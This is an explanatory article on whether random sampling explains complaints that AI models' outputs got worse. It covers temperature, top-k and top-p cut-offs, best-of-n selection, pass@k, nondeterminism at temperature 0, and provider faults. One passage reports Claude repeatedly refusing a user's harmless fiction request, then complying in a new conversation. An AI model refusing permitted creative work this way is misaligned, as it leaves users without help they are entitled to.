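# Does sampling variance explain reports that an AI model's outputs got worse?

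## How a reply is drawn, and what a report of worse outputs could mean

In September 2026, users of OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra complained about the quality of its work. On September 12, the product lead of Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software, announced that the team had found and fixed several faults, according to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026).

Complaints that a model "got worse" are common, but not all of them lead to a fault. The software developer Willison (2025) remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that they often turn out to have no basis, but he gave no count and was introducing a case that was real. A sincere complaint can be mistaken because a language model draws its replies at random, so the same model can answer a request well in the morning and badly in the afternoon. Sampling variance means the differences between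 replies, or between test scores, that arise from this random drawing when the model and its settings stay the same.

### From probabilities to a reply

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input is the user's request, any instructions the product adds, and whatever the model has already written. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler, a separate piece of software, then makes a weighted random draw, so a token with a probability of 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. The software adds the drawn token to the text, and the process repeats with new probabilities until the reply ends.

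The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities at each step. For a request x and a reply made of the tokens y₁ to y_T:

P(reply | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

This product shrinks quickly. Suppose a reply is 500 tokens long and the most likely token at each step has a probability of 99%. The chance that the sampler picks the most likely token all 500 times is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.7%. Two people who send the same request should therefore expect different replies, even when one token is nearly certain at each step.

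Most of these differences are harmless, since there are many good ways to word an answer, but a few tokens matter much more. For example, a user might ask for a short function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the items in order. To use invented numbers, the model might early in its reply give 80% probability to tokens that begin a loop, which keeps the order, and 20% to tokens that begin a conversion to a set, a data structure that discards it. Every later probability depends on which token is drawn, so the model will usually continue with the approach it has started. Models that reason before they answer have some chance to notice a bad start, but their reasoning also consists of drawn tokens. When a model works as an agent, running tools over many steps, one unlucky early choice can send an hour of work in the wrong direction.

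A request therefore has a distribution of replies, some better than others. If the function works in 80% of draws, one user in five gets a broken one at the first attempt even when the service is running as it should. If someone sends the request twice, a week apart, the chance of a good reply followed by a bad one is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, and the chance of the reverse order is the same. Chance therefore produces apparent improvements as often as apparent declines, but people have much less reason to post about an improvement.

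### Settings that shape the draw

Whoever runs the sampler can adjust how it draws tokens. The lower the temperature, the more the sampler favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a specification for programs that call language models, allows temperatures between 0 and 2. Top-k and top-p drop unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps a set number of the most likely tokens, and top-p keeps just enough of them for their probabilities to reach a chosen total, such as 0.95.

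The number of candidate replies is also a setting. In best-of-n, the model produces n candidates and a selector keeps the one with the highest score. The score can come from a test suite, a scoring model, the text's likelihood or a person.

Default sampling settings, and whether a customer can change them, differ from model to model, even within one company. On the platform for Kimi, a family of Chinese models, the default temperature is 0.0 for the moonshot-v1 series, 0.6 for the kimi-k2 series and 1.0 for the kimi-k2-thinking series. A developer who moved from moonshot-v1 to kimi-k2-thinking and kept the default temperature would have gone from greedy decoding to a random draw. For kimi-k2.6, the customer cannot change the temperature, top-p is fixed at 0.95, and each request returns one reply.

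Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 also no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, and ignores their values in requests, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. A program that set temperature to 0 for the previous model keeps running after the switch without an error message, but its replies may well vary more than before. OpenAI's interface can instead reject the request. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, parameter support differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. A developer in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* requested a temperature of 0.1 from the small model GPT-5-nano and got an error saying that only the default of 1 was supported, so the developer at least learned that the setting had no effect.

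Customers of these newer models can often still choose the reasoning effort, which sets how much a model thinks before it answers. This is not a sampling setting, because it doesn't change the rule for picking each token, but it can affect quality, and its default can change. A contributor to another OpenAI forum thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, complained that the default effort kept changing with each new model in the GPT-5 family. The default also affected whether a model would accept a temperature. When a request left the effort unset, GPT-5.4 accepted one but GPT-5.5 did not.

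### The snapshot and the product around it

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers from which it computes probabilities. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of those weights. When a company promises that it has not changed a model, it usually means the snapshot. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that the weights behind a given model ID stay the same, while the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic around them can change. Updates to these parts occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. If a previously stable model ID starts to behave unexpectedly, Anthropic names an infrastructure update as "the most likely cause". That explanation is reasonable for a difference that persists over many requests, but a single odd reply is more likely to be due to chance.

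A model's name does not always identify a single snapshot. In 2025 Anthropic offered aliases that automatically pointed to the newest snapshot of a model, so a program that used one could switch snapshots without any change to its code. However, an ID without a date is not always an alias; claude-sonnet-4-6 names a single snapshot.

Most people use the model through a product, where more parts can change. The harness is the software around the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not normally see), the tools, and the handling of memory. The serving system is the machines and programs that run the model. A product can also contain many feature flags, which turn pieces of behaviour on or off. In an earlier inquiry into Codex, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that the team had audited and removed over 60 feature flags and was removing 80 more.

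A person using a chat app can normally see the model's name and perhaps choose the reasoning effort. A developer who calls the model directly can name a snapshot, write the system prompt and set whatever sampling settings the model accepts. Neither can see the router, the classifiers or the hardware. A developer's complaint about a named snapshot with a known harness therefore has many fewer possible causes than a complaint from the app.

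### Explanations of "it got worse"

The simplest explanation is that nothing changed and some users got bad replies by chance. In that case, bad replies occur at the same rate per request as before, scattered across users and dates, and a user who tries again has the same odds as ever. The number of complaints can still rise and fall, because a product gains users and a popular post prompts others to report their own bad replies. This makes a real problem hard to recognize in its early weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to changes in the company's coding tool, and describes the first reports as "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback".

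*I used to love Claude* (Grush, 2026), a columnist's account of growing friction with the chatbot, gives a good example of recovery on retry. Grush was sketching a story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to help, and kept refusing however often Grush explained that this was fiction. Grush then used the same prompts with the same model in a new conversation and got the story without objection, as one would expect if the model declines the request in some fraction of draws.

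Only a new conversation could give a fresh draw, because in the old one the model computed its next probabilities from text that included the refusal and the argument about it. One unlucky token can make the rest of a conversation worse, and a user can mistake that chance result for a lasting change in the model.

Grush's theory was that Anthropic had tightened its safety rules, since refusals had become more frequent over some weeks and across several models. A single successful retry cannot rule that out. If the refusal rate had risen from 5% to 20%, a second attempt would still succeed 80% of the time. The poll of 168 votes beside the column doesn't settle the question either. In the poll, 36% said Claude pushed back too hard, 14% had seen the problem once or twice, and 39% had not seen it. An unchanged refusal rate could produce this spread among people with different requests, and so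 could a change that affected only some of them.

Selection can make a user's first impression of a model too favorable. New users have often seen the company's demonstrations and the results other users thought worth sharing, and at first they may keep only the best of several attempts. Ordinary outputs are worse on average than selected ones, so users become disappointed soon after they start. The timing should depend on when each user started. For example, people who join in June would be disappointed in June or July, and people who join in October that autumn. Repeated tests of the model would show no change.

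A launch makes this pattern harder to see, because many people adopt the new model in the same week and can grow disappointed together. According to Tibo, public reports of worse performance in Codex increased around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025. The launch changed both the model and users' expectations, so the timing alone favours neither explanation. Users may also move on to harder work as they grow confident. The Codex team found that setups had become more complex over time, with more outside tools connected.

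Habituation can lead to reports of decline at much the same time as selection. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* includes the theory that users get used to what once felt magical and start to notice the flaws. In that case the outputs are as good as ever and the user's standard has risen, whereas under selection the first outputs were better than the model's average. To help tell the two apart, a user can mix saved replies with new ones, remove the dates, and rate them all. The old replies should still stand out if they were picked for their quality, but not if only the user's standard has risen. They would also stand out after a real decline, so a folder of favourites is poor evidence that a model has changed.

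People use "sampling" to mean both chance variation between replies and changes to the sampling settings, but these are different explanations for worse outputs. While the settings stay fixed, users receive different draws from the same distribution of replies. Raising the temperature, altering top-p or cutting the number of candidates from four to one can change the distribution itself. The weights stay the same, but somebody has changed the service on a particular day and could reverse the change. In the earlier example, a bad setting might lower the share of working functions from 80% to 70%. Nobody could see this in one reply, but it would show in a few hundred replies from before and after the date. A change in settings can also leave the average the same but widen the spread, giving users more very bad replies and more very good ones, which a test that reports only an average score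 would miss.

A real change in the weights, the serving system or the harness should also cause a shift on a particular date that shows up in repeated tests, and often a second shift when engineers undo it. Willison described a case with both shifts, in which a faulty rollout degraded some replies from Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours in August 2025. From outside the company, such a fault can look the same as a changed sampling setting. Developers can rule out a changed setting by keeping the settings fixed, if the model accepts them, but everyone else needs the company to check.

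A real fault may affect only some users, which makes retrying a weaker test. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that sent requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% of those to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. If the router had chosen a server afresh for each request, more than 99% of retries in the early days would have reached a correct one, and the bug would have looked like bad luck. But the routing was "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. The affected users had repeated failures, while most others noticed nothing.

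A single wave of complaints can have several causes. The faults that OpenAI fixed in September 2026 included badly configured engines, which measurably lowered quality for the requests they handled, and an optional experiment in handling long conversations, which could make the model stop early or answer an old message. The experiment affected 4,000 to 5,000 users, according to a rough estimate in Sina's account. A third problem came from skills, which are packaged instructions that a model can call on. Some skills written for earlier models triggered too often with the new one or kept it from checking its work. These faults can explain complaints from the users they affected, but other users could have complained in the same week, in much the same words, after a few unlucky draws.

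## How temperature and token cut-offs change quality

A company, or a developer with access to the sampler, can alter the quality of a model's replies without changing its weights. The best-known setting for this is temperature, which in its normal range has a fairly small effect on how often most models are right but a larger effect on how much their replies vary.

### The temperature formula

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is:

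p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The sum runs over all the tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. A small T widens the gaps between the scores before the exponential function is applied, and a large T narrows them. For a vocabulary of just three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are (rounded):

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
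|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The tokens keep the same ranking by probability at every temperature. At T = 1 the sampler uses the model's own probabilities, and as T approaches 0 the top token's probability approaches 1. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software uses greedy decoding at that setting.

A real vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens or more, and at most points in a text nearly all of them would be absurd. This makes high temperatures riskier than they appear in the table. Suppose one sensible token has a score 20 points above each of 100,000 bad ones. At T = 1, the bad tokens have a combined probability of about 0.02%. At T = 1.3, they have about 2%, a hundred times as much, even though the probability of each one is still only about one in five million.

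### Top-k and top-p, step by step

Top-k and top-p remove this long tail of unlikely tokens before the draw. For top-k, the sampler keeps the k most probable tokens and divides each of their probabilities by their total so that they again add up to 1. With k = 2 and the probabilities for T = 1 above, the sampler drops the third token, and the remaining probabilities of 0.67 and 0.24 become 0.73 and 0.27.

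Top-p sampling also sorts the tokens, then keeps them from the most probable down until their total probability reaches p. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, it keeps two tokens, which total 0.91. At T = 2, the same two total only 0.81, so it keeps all three. Top-p therefore keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated, whereas top-k always keeps the same number, even when only one token makes sense.

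Temperature also affects the two rules differently, as La Rosa (2026) explains in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*. Top-k keeps the same tokens at any temperature, because temperature doesn't change their order. Top-p can keep different tokens depending on whether the software applies the temperature before or after the cut-off. By default, llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, applies the cut-off first. Two services could therefore run the same weights with the same stated settings and still draw from different sets of tokens. In La Rosa's main tests at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, though, reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

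A badly chosen or faulty cut-off can also lower quality. A very low p leaves only one token in most steps, which is close to greedy decoding. A fault in the cut-off code can remove good tokens, as one in Anthropic's top-k code did in 2025.

### How small slips add up

A reply can contain hundreds or thousands of draws, so a tiny chance of a harmful token at each one can matter a great deal. If the chance is q at each token, and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one harmful token in n tokens is:

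1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a bad one, a reply of 200 tokens has an 18% chance of containing at least one bad token. If the chance per token rises to 0.3%, that figure rises to 45%. An increase of 0.2 percentage points per token, too small to notice by looking at the probabilities, would therefore more than double the share of affected replies. Even at the lower rate, a reply of 2,000 tokens has an 86% chance of containing at least one bad token.

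The formula overestimates the chance of a bad reply for models that can correct their own mistakes, so q should count only the tokens from which the reply does not recover. This rate is hard to measure. Still, the formula explains why quality can hold steady over a range of temperatures and then fall suddenly. In the example with 100,000 bad tokens, a 200-token reply has a 4% chance of containing at least one of them at T = 1 and a 98% chance at T = 1.3.

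La Rosa's results fit this account. As the temperature rose towards 2.0, each of three models collapsed earlier on a task with longer answers (a median of 398 tokens) than on one with shorter answers (212 tokens). But the tasks also differed in subject and format, so length may not be the only reason.

### Controlled studies of temperature and accuracy

Most default temperatures lie between 0.6 and 1.0. La Rosa lists 0.6 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 for llama.cpp, and 1.0 in OpenAI's and Anthropic's API references, although Mistral suggests 0.15 for some of its models.

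Researchers have mostly found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 has small effects on accuracy. In a 2024 study, for example, Renze and Guven gave multiple-choice problems to nine models, using five prompting methods and temperatures from 0.0 to 1.6. They found no statistically significant difference between 0.0 and 1.0, according to *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). That paper also notes two weaknesses in the study: the nine models did no extended reasoning, and averaging over the prompting methods could have hidden effects that depended on the prompt.

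Tests of newer models gave similar results. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about rarely mentioned knowledge, keeping every other setting the same. It tested four models whose weights anyone can download: GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6. The share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points for any model, no more than chance would produce.

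*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested four temperatures from 0 to 1 in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the combinations. For a given model, accuracy at the best and worst temperatures rarely differed by more than 3 points, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart on documents of about 32,000 tokens. A user could hardly notice a loss of 3 points, because a fall in success rate from 80% to 77% adds only one failure in about 33 requests.

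A few models are more sensitive to temperature. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores stayed within 0.02 between temperatures of 0 and 1. But Falcon-7B, a small, older model, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one set of questions.

Losses were much larger in La Rosa's experiment, which included temperatures above the usual defaults. It covered thirteen open-weight models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Each model answered 50 grade-school math problems from the test GSM8K and 50 ten-option questions from the test MMLU-Pro, with three attempts at each. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. At 1.0, only Llama-3.1-8B had declined noticeably, by 8 points.

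When the six models failed, the share of replies that ran to the length limit or gave no usable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, but wrong answers did not increase. La Rosa had another model, Claude Fable 5.1, label a sample of 152 replies with the temperatures hidden. Every Llama-3.1 reply in the sample that hit the length limit at a temperature of 1.3 was degenerate text, while every one that hit it at 0.7 was still coherent. An excessive temperature is therefore a plausible cause of rambling or gibberish, but a less likely cause of neat, confident replies that are wrong.

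Training also affects how well a model tolerates high temperature. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model but were trained differently afterwards, and Hermes lost 19 points while Llama lost 38. If a company trains a new version of a model and keeps the old temperature, that setting could therefore suit the new version worse or better than it suited the old one.

Cut-offs helped only where the temperature had already lowered accuracy. At 1.3, every cut-off rule that La Rosa tried improved the fragile models' accuracy, and the best rule for each model and task restored it to within 6 points of its level at 0.7. At 0.7 and 1.0, no rule reliably improved on plain temperature sampling for the robust models, and the largest gain was 3.3 points. These results held for top-k, top-p and min-p, a newer rule whose reported benefits other researchers dispute. Switching one standard cut-off for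 another is therefore unlikely to explain a visible decline in a service that runs a robust model at an ordinary temperature.

La Rosa's estimates for single models are imprecise because each task had only 50 questions. The first 50 MMLU-Pro questions also all concern business, but a second set, drawn from all 14 subjects, reproduced the much larger drop for Llama-3.1-8B. The models were small and ran with their thinking mode off. A brief check of Qwen3-8B with thinking on found a 10-point drop, but on only 25 questions. All of these studies also used questions with fairly short answers, so they are weak evidence about an agent that writes code for an hour, where many more draws can go wrong.

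### Average quality and spread

An unchanged average can hide a large change in what users experience. To take an invented example, a model with greedy decoding might always answer seven of ten questions correctly and always miss the other three. Its accuracy is 70%. At a higher temperature, it might answer each of the seven correctly 85% of the time and each of the three 35% of the time. The accuracy is again 70%:

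(7 × 0.85 + 3 × 0.35) / 10 = 0.70

But the replies are now much less consistent. If the chance of success on a question is p, the probability that two attempts give one success and one failure is 2p(1 − p). This is 25.5% for the seven questions and 45.5% for the three, or about 32% on average. With greedy decoding, if it worked perfectly, it would be zero. Someone who repeated old requests after the change would find that some that used to work now fail and some that used to fail now work, though they might not think to retry the ones that had failed.

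*AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) measured how accurately and consistently language models sorted texts at different temperatures. GPT-4.1's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for missed cases and false alarms, was 0.657 at temperature 0, 0.636 at 1.0 and 0.650 at 1.5, so it didn't decline steadily. Temperature had a larger effect on some other models' consistency across three runs. Mistral Large's consistency fell from 0.973 at temperature 0 to 0.828 at 1.5 in one task, and from 0.911 to 0.611 in another. Because these accuracy and consistency figures come from different models, they don't show that any one model stayed accurate while becoming less consistent.

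An average over many questions can also hide gains on some and losses on others. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) tracked how the chance of success on individual questions changed with temperature, and found that harder questions were less likely to share efficient temperatures, though the trend was weak. In the study of questions about documents, temperature could substantially affect particular skills, especially combining information from several documents. A user who mostly makes one kind of request may therefore be right that a new setting made the model worse for them, even if the provider's overall score hasn't changed.

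### Why a low temperature is not always better

A high temperature lets in bad tokens, but a temperature of 0 is not necessarily the safest setting. It makes the model pick the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding), which can lead to a different answer from the one the model would give most often if sampled repeatedly.

For example, a model might have three ways to begin solving a problem, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The first leads to a wrong answer and the other two to the right one. Greedy decoding always takes the first, so it is wrong every time, while random draws at T = 1 are right 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature to only 0.5 raises the chance of the bad start to 47% and cuts the success rate to 53%.

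A user who asks such a question at temperature 0 will see the same failure on every retry. The failure will look like a fixed defect in the model, while a user of a randomly sampled service would attribute it to bad luck. If the provider had recently lowered the temperature to 0, the first user could correctly report that a request that used to work most of the time now never works.

Low temperatures can also cause repetition. After a phrase has appeared a few times, another repeat may become the most likely continuation, and greedy decoding will then keep repeating it. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended the default temperature of 1.0 because lower values could lead to looping or worse performance, particularly on complex math and reasoning. Developers who had learned to set a low temperature for careful work could therefore have made Gemini 3's outputs worse.

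A low temperature also reduces variety. If a user asks for a slogan in ten separate conversations at temperature 0, most of the replies will probably be the same. A higher temperature makes them differ, but Peeperkorn and colleagues found in 2024 that the added variation did not necessarily amount to meaningful novelty, according to *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025). A complaint that a model's writing has become dull is therefore weak evidence that someone lowered its temperature.

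### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now allow

Customers have less and less control over these settings. Google used to advise against changing them, but when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on July 21, 2026, it deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k. Its interface ignores all three for these models, and Google has announced that the same change applies to all later Gemini models and that future generations will return an error. The request settings in Google's *Gemini Interactions API*, a reference that covers Gemini 4 Argon, include a thinking level but none of the three. Google recommends that developers who want more consistent replies write explicit rules into the system instruction instead. Such rules can make the desired tokens more probable, but the sampler still draws at random.

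A developer could lose control of the temperature setting without choosing to. On October 8, 2026, Google announced that it was automatically routing requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A program that requested the older model at a temperature of 0.2 would have received replies from the newer one, at whatever temperature Google uses. If the replies became more erratic, the new weights and the lost setting would both be possible causes.

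OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not accept a temperature setting while its reasoning is on, according to LiteLLM, which makes software for calling many companies' models through one interface. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning efforts from low to max and no option to turn reasoning off, so customers cannot set a temperature for Astra. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5-nano already accepted only the default temperature. In the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, one user objected that being a reasoning model did not justify leaving out the setting.

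Anthropic removed the sampling settings in stages. In 2025 it told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set temperature or top-p, but not both. According to OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7 then dropped support for temperature, top-p and top-k, and Claude Sonnet 5 later did the same. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* doesn't mention temperature. It describes effort as the control for the depth, speed and cost of the model's thinking, which is always on. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, whereas Claude Opus 5 defaulted to high, so a developer looking for a changed setting that explains a drop in quality should check effort before temperature.

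Customers' own sampling settings can therefore explain few of today's complaints about the leading companies' newest models. Chat app users could rarely change these settings. The settings are still a good first thing to check for older models and for open-weight models, which people can run with any temperature and cut-off. The companies still choose sampling settings for their newest models, and customers can't directly see whether those settings change.

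Removing these settings can itself cause partly justified complaints. A newer model may well be better on average, but a program that relied on temperature 0 for nearly identical output can still break.

### Why replies vary even at temperature 0

Such a program was probably never perfectly consistent. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes how one model can give different replies to the same request depending on the hardware, the software and the other requests the server is handling. This can happen even with greedy decoding, which in theory involves no chance and should always give the same reply.

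The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. A computer that keeps only three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and round to 100, then add another 0.4 and get 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, but computing a single token takes a huge number of additions, and the errors build up.

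The order of the additions can change with the type of chip and with the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. A user cannot control the batch because it depends on who else is using the service at that moment.

Greedy decoding makes tiny rounding errors matter more at some steps. If two tokens have probabilities of 50.01% and 49.99%, a rounding error can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then always picks the other token. At T = 1, the same error would change each token's chance by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the two replies can become very different. A long chain of reasoning has more near-ties, so it has more chances to diverge.

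The effect on test scores can be large. Kübler and colleagues report that in experiments by Yuan and colleagues (2025), accuracy differed by up to 9% between runs that should in theory have been equivalent, and that reasoning models varied more than others. That maximum is three times the usual gap between the best and worst temperatures in the study of questions about documents, although the models and tasks were different. Scores also depend on the software that runs the model. La Rosa cites a 2026 study in which Masoudian and colleagues ran three models through five such programs and got different scores even with greedy decoding. In the sorting task above, Mistral Large's consistency was 0.911 at temperature 0, which is another sign that this setting doesn't guarantee repeatable replies.

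To a user who can't see the server, this looks much like sampling variance, though strictly it is not, because the sampler makes no random draw. One difference is that a provider can shift the results for everyone at once by moving to new hardware or software, even with the weights and temperature unchanged.

Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, does not guarantee identical replies either. The same seed gives the same sequence of random numbers, but rounding can still change the probabilities the sampler applies them to. La Rosa recorded a seed for every reply but could not promise identical results, because the server handled up to eight requests at once. A developer who saved a reply at temperature 0 last month and gets a different one today therefore can't conclude from this alone that the model has changed.

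## What drawing several candidates and keeping the best does to quality

Changing the number of candidate replies can shift accuracy by tens of percentage points, even when the weights and temperature stay the same, while changing the temperature within its normal range usually shifts accuracy by only a few points.

### How best-of-n works

In best-of-n, the user sees only the candidate that the selector scores highest. The method needs no extra training, but generating n candidates takes roughly n times as much compute as generating one.

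The candidates have to differ, so best-of-n needs a temperature above 0, and the best temperature depends on n. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the original Codex model in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For a version with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. The higher temperature works better for a hundred attempts because it makes them vary more, and only one has to work. A service tuned for many candidates and then switched to one would therefore also run at too high a temperature.

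Software that uses best-of-n can't show a reply while the model is still writing it, because it can't choose the best candidate until all of them are complete. OpenAI gives this restriction in its documentation for `best_of`, an option in its older text-completion interface. Seeing a reply appear word by word doesn't rule out best-of-n, though, because an app could choose the reply first and then display it gradually.

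### Ways to choose among candidates

Best-of-n succeeds only if at least one candidate is good and the selector picks a good one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, multiplies the separate probabilities of these two events. The probability of having a good candidate rises predictably with n, while the probability of picking one depends on the selector, which can be anything from a test suite to a person choosing a favourite.

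For code, the software usually runs each candidate against a set of tests and keeps one that passes. A proof checker does the same for formal mathematics, and is more reliable because it doesn't accept wrong proofs.

Most requests, such as one for a cover letter, have no test. A company can instead train a scoring model, often called a reward model, on pairs of replies in which people have marked the one they prefer. The scoring model then predicts how much people would like each new candidate.

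Majority vote needs no extra model. The software compares the candidates' final answers and returns the most common one, so it suits math problems better than essays. It helps when the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives the right answer in 60% of draws, a vote among many draws will almost always be right. But if it gives one particular wrong answer in 40% of draws and the right one in 27%, adding more draws makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

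The last common selector is likelihood, the probability that the model itself gave to the text. `best_of` in the GPT-3 interface used this selector, and its name misled people. OpenAI's documentation defines the "best" completion as the one with the "highest log probability per token", which is the most predictable text but not necessarily the best answer.

*Rethinking best_of in GPT-3* describes four engineers at a large technology company who were sorting texts into categories with the largest GPT-3 model. Even with `best_of` set to 5, the results were too poor to use. Their prompt barely explained the categories, so the model's most probable answer was often wrong, and drawing five times only found that answer more reliably. After the prompt was rewritten to include examples from both extremes, a much smaller model did better with a single draw.

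The words "per token" in OpenAI's definition also matter, because multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens would favour short replies. Each extra token makes the product smaller. A reply of 10 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a total probability of 11%, while a reply of 40 tokens with a probability of 0.94 each has a total of 8%, even though each of its tokens is more probable. Chen and colleagues found that choosing by the average log probability per token beat a random pick, while choosing by the sum could do slightly worse than random.

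The gain from drawing several candidates depends on how one is selected. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" measured this with Codex-S, a version of Codex with additional training on correct functions. With one draw per problem, Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems. With 100 draws per problem, it solved 44.5% when the candidate with the highest average log probability was kept, and 77.5% when the problems' own tests were used to choose. Both methods had the same number of candidates, so the 33-point difference came from the selector.

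### The gain when quality varies by degree

Suppose the quality of replies to a request follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the selector always finds the best candidate. Measure quality in standard deviations from the mean. The best of n candidates is below some level x only if all n are below it, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw is below x. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the best candidate, and averaging x over that density gives its expected quality:

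E_n = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ is the bell curve itself, and the integral runs over all values of x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version of this formula, which also covers the second best, third best and so on. The integral has no simple solution for most n, but a computer can evaluate it. The second column below comes from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, and the third applies those values to replies with an average rating of 70 and a standard deviation of 10.

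| Candidates | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 80.3 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 87.7 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 93.4 |

The gains shrink quickly. Going from one candidate to four raises the expected best by 1.03 standard deviations, while going from 16 to 64 raises it by only 0.58, despite adding 48 candidates. An upper bound on the expected best of n candidates is √(2 log n), using the natural logarithm. This bound is much too high for small n, but it shows how slow the growth eventually becomes, since doubling the bound requires raising n to the fourth power.

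Best-of-n has an even larger effect on very bad replies. A single reply falls in the worst fifth of the distribution 20% of the time. The best of four falls there only if all four candidates do, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. With four candidates and a perfect selector, a user would get such a reply about once in 625 requests. If the service switched to drawing one candidate, the user would get one about once in five requests.

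Real selectors make errors, which reduces the gain. If the score equals the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gain is E_n, the gain from a perfect selector, multiplied by the correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.7, the candidate chosen from four averages 0.72 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.03.

### Pass@k for tasks with a right answer

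For tasks that a reply either passes or fails, the calculation is simpler. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.3, pass@k is 51% for two attempts, 76% for four and 97% for ten. Pass@k is also an upper limit on the success rate of best-of-k, which reaches it only with a perfect selector.

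Researchers have to estimate p from a sample. The obvious method, putting the observed success rate into the formula, underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose p is 0.3 and someone draws only four attempts. They will see no successes 24% of the time and estimate pass@4 as 0%, and they will see one success 41% of the time and estimate it as 68%. Averaged over all possible results, the estimate is 61%, compared with the true value of 76%.

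Chen and colleagues use an estimator without this bias. They draw n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c that succeed, and compute:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no success. If three of ten attempts succeed, 35 of the 210 possible groups of four contain only failures, and the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 35/210, or 83%. This estimate is higher than 76%, but over many repetitions the estimates average out to the true value. The researchers drew 200 attempts per problem so that single estimates would vary less.

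### Why unequal difficulty changes the curve

A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts overall will usually solve fewer than 76% of tasks with four attempts at each, the rate it would reach if all tasks were equally hard. In an extreme case, the model might have a 60% chance of solving each task in one half of the set and no chance on the rest. It would still average 30% with one attempt per task, but with four it would solve 97% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall.

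Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that solved problems from the MATH test in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. They actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

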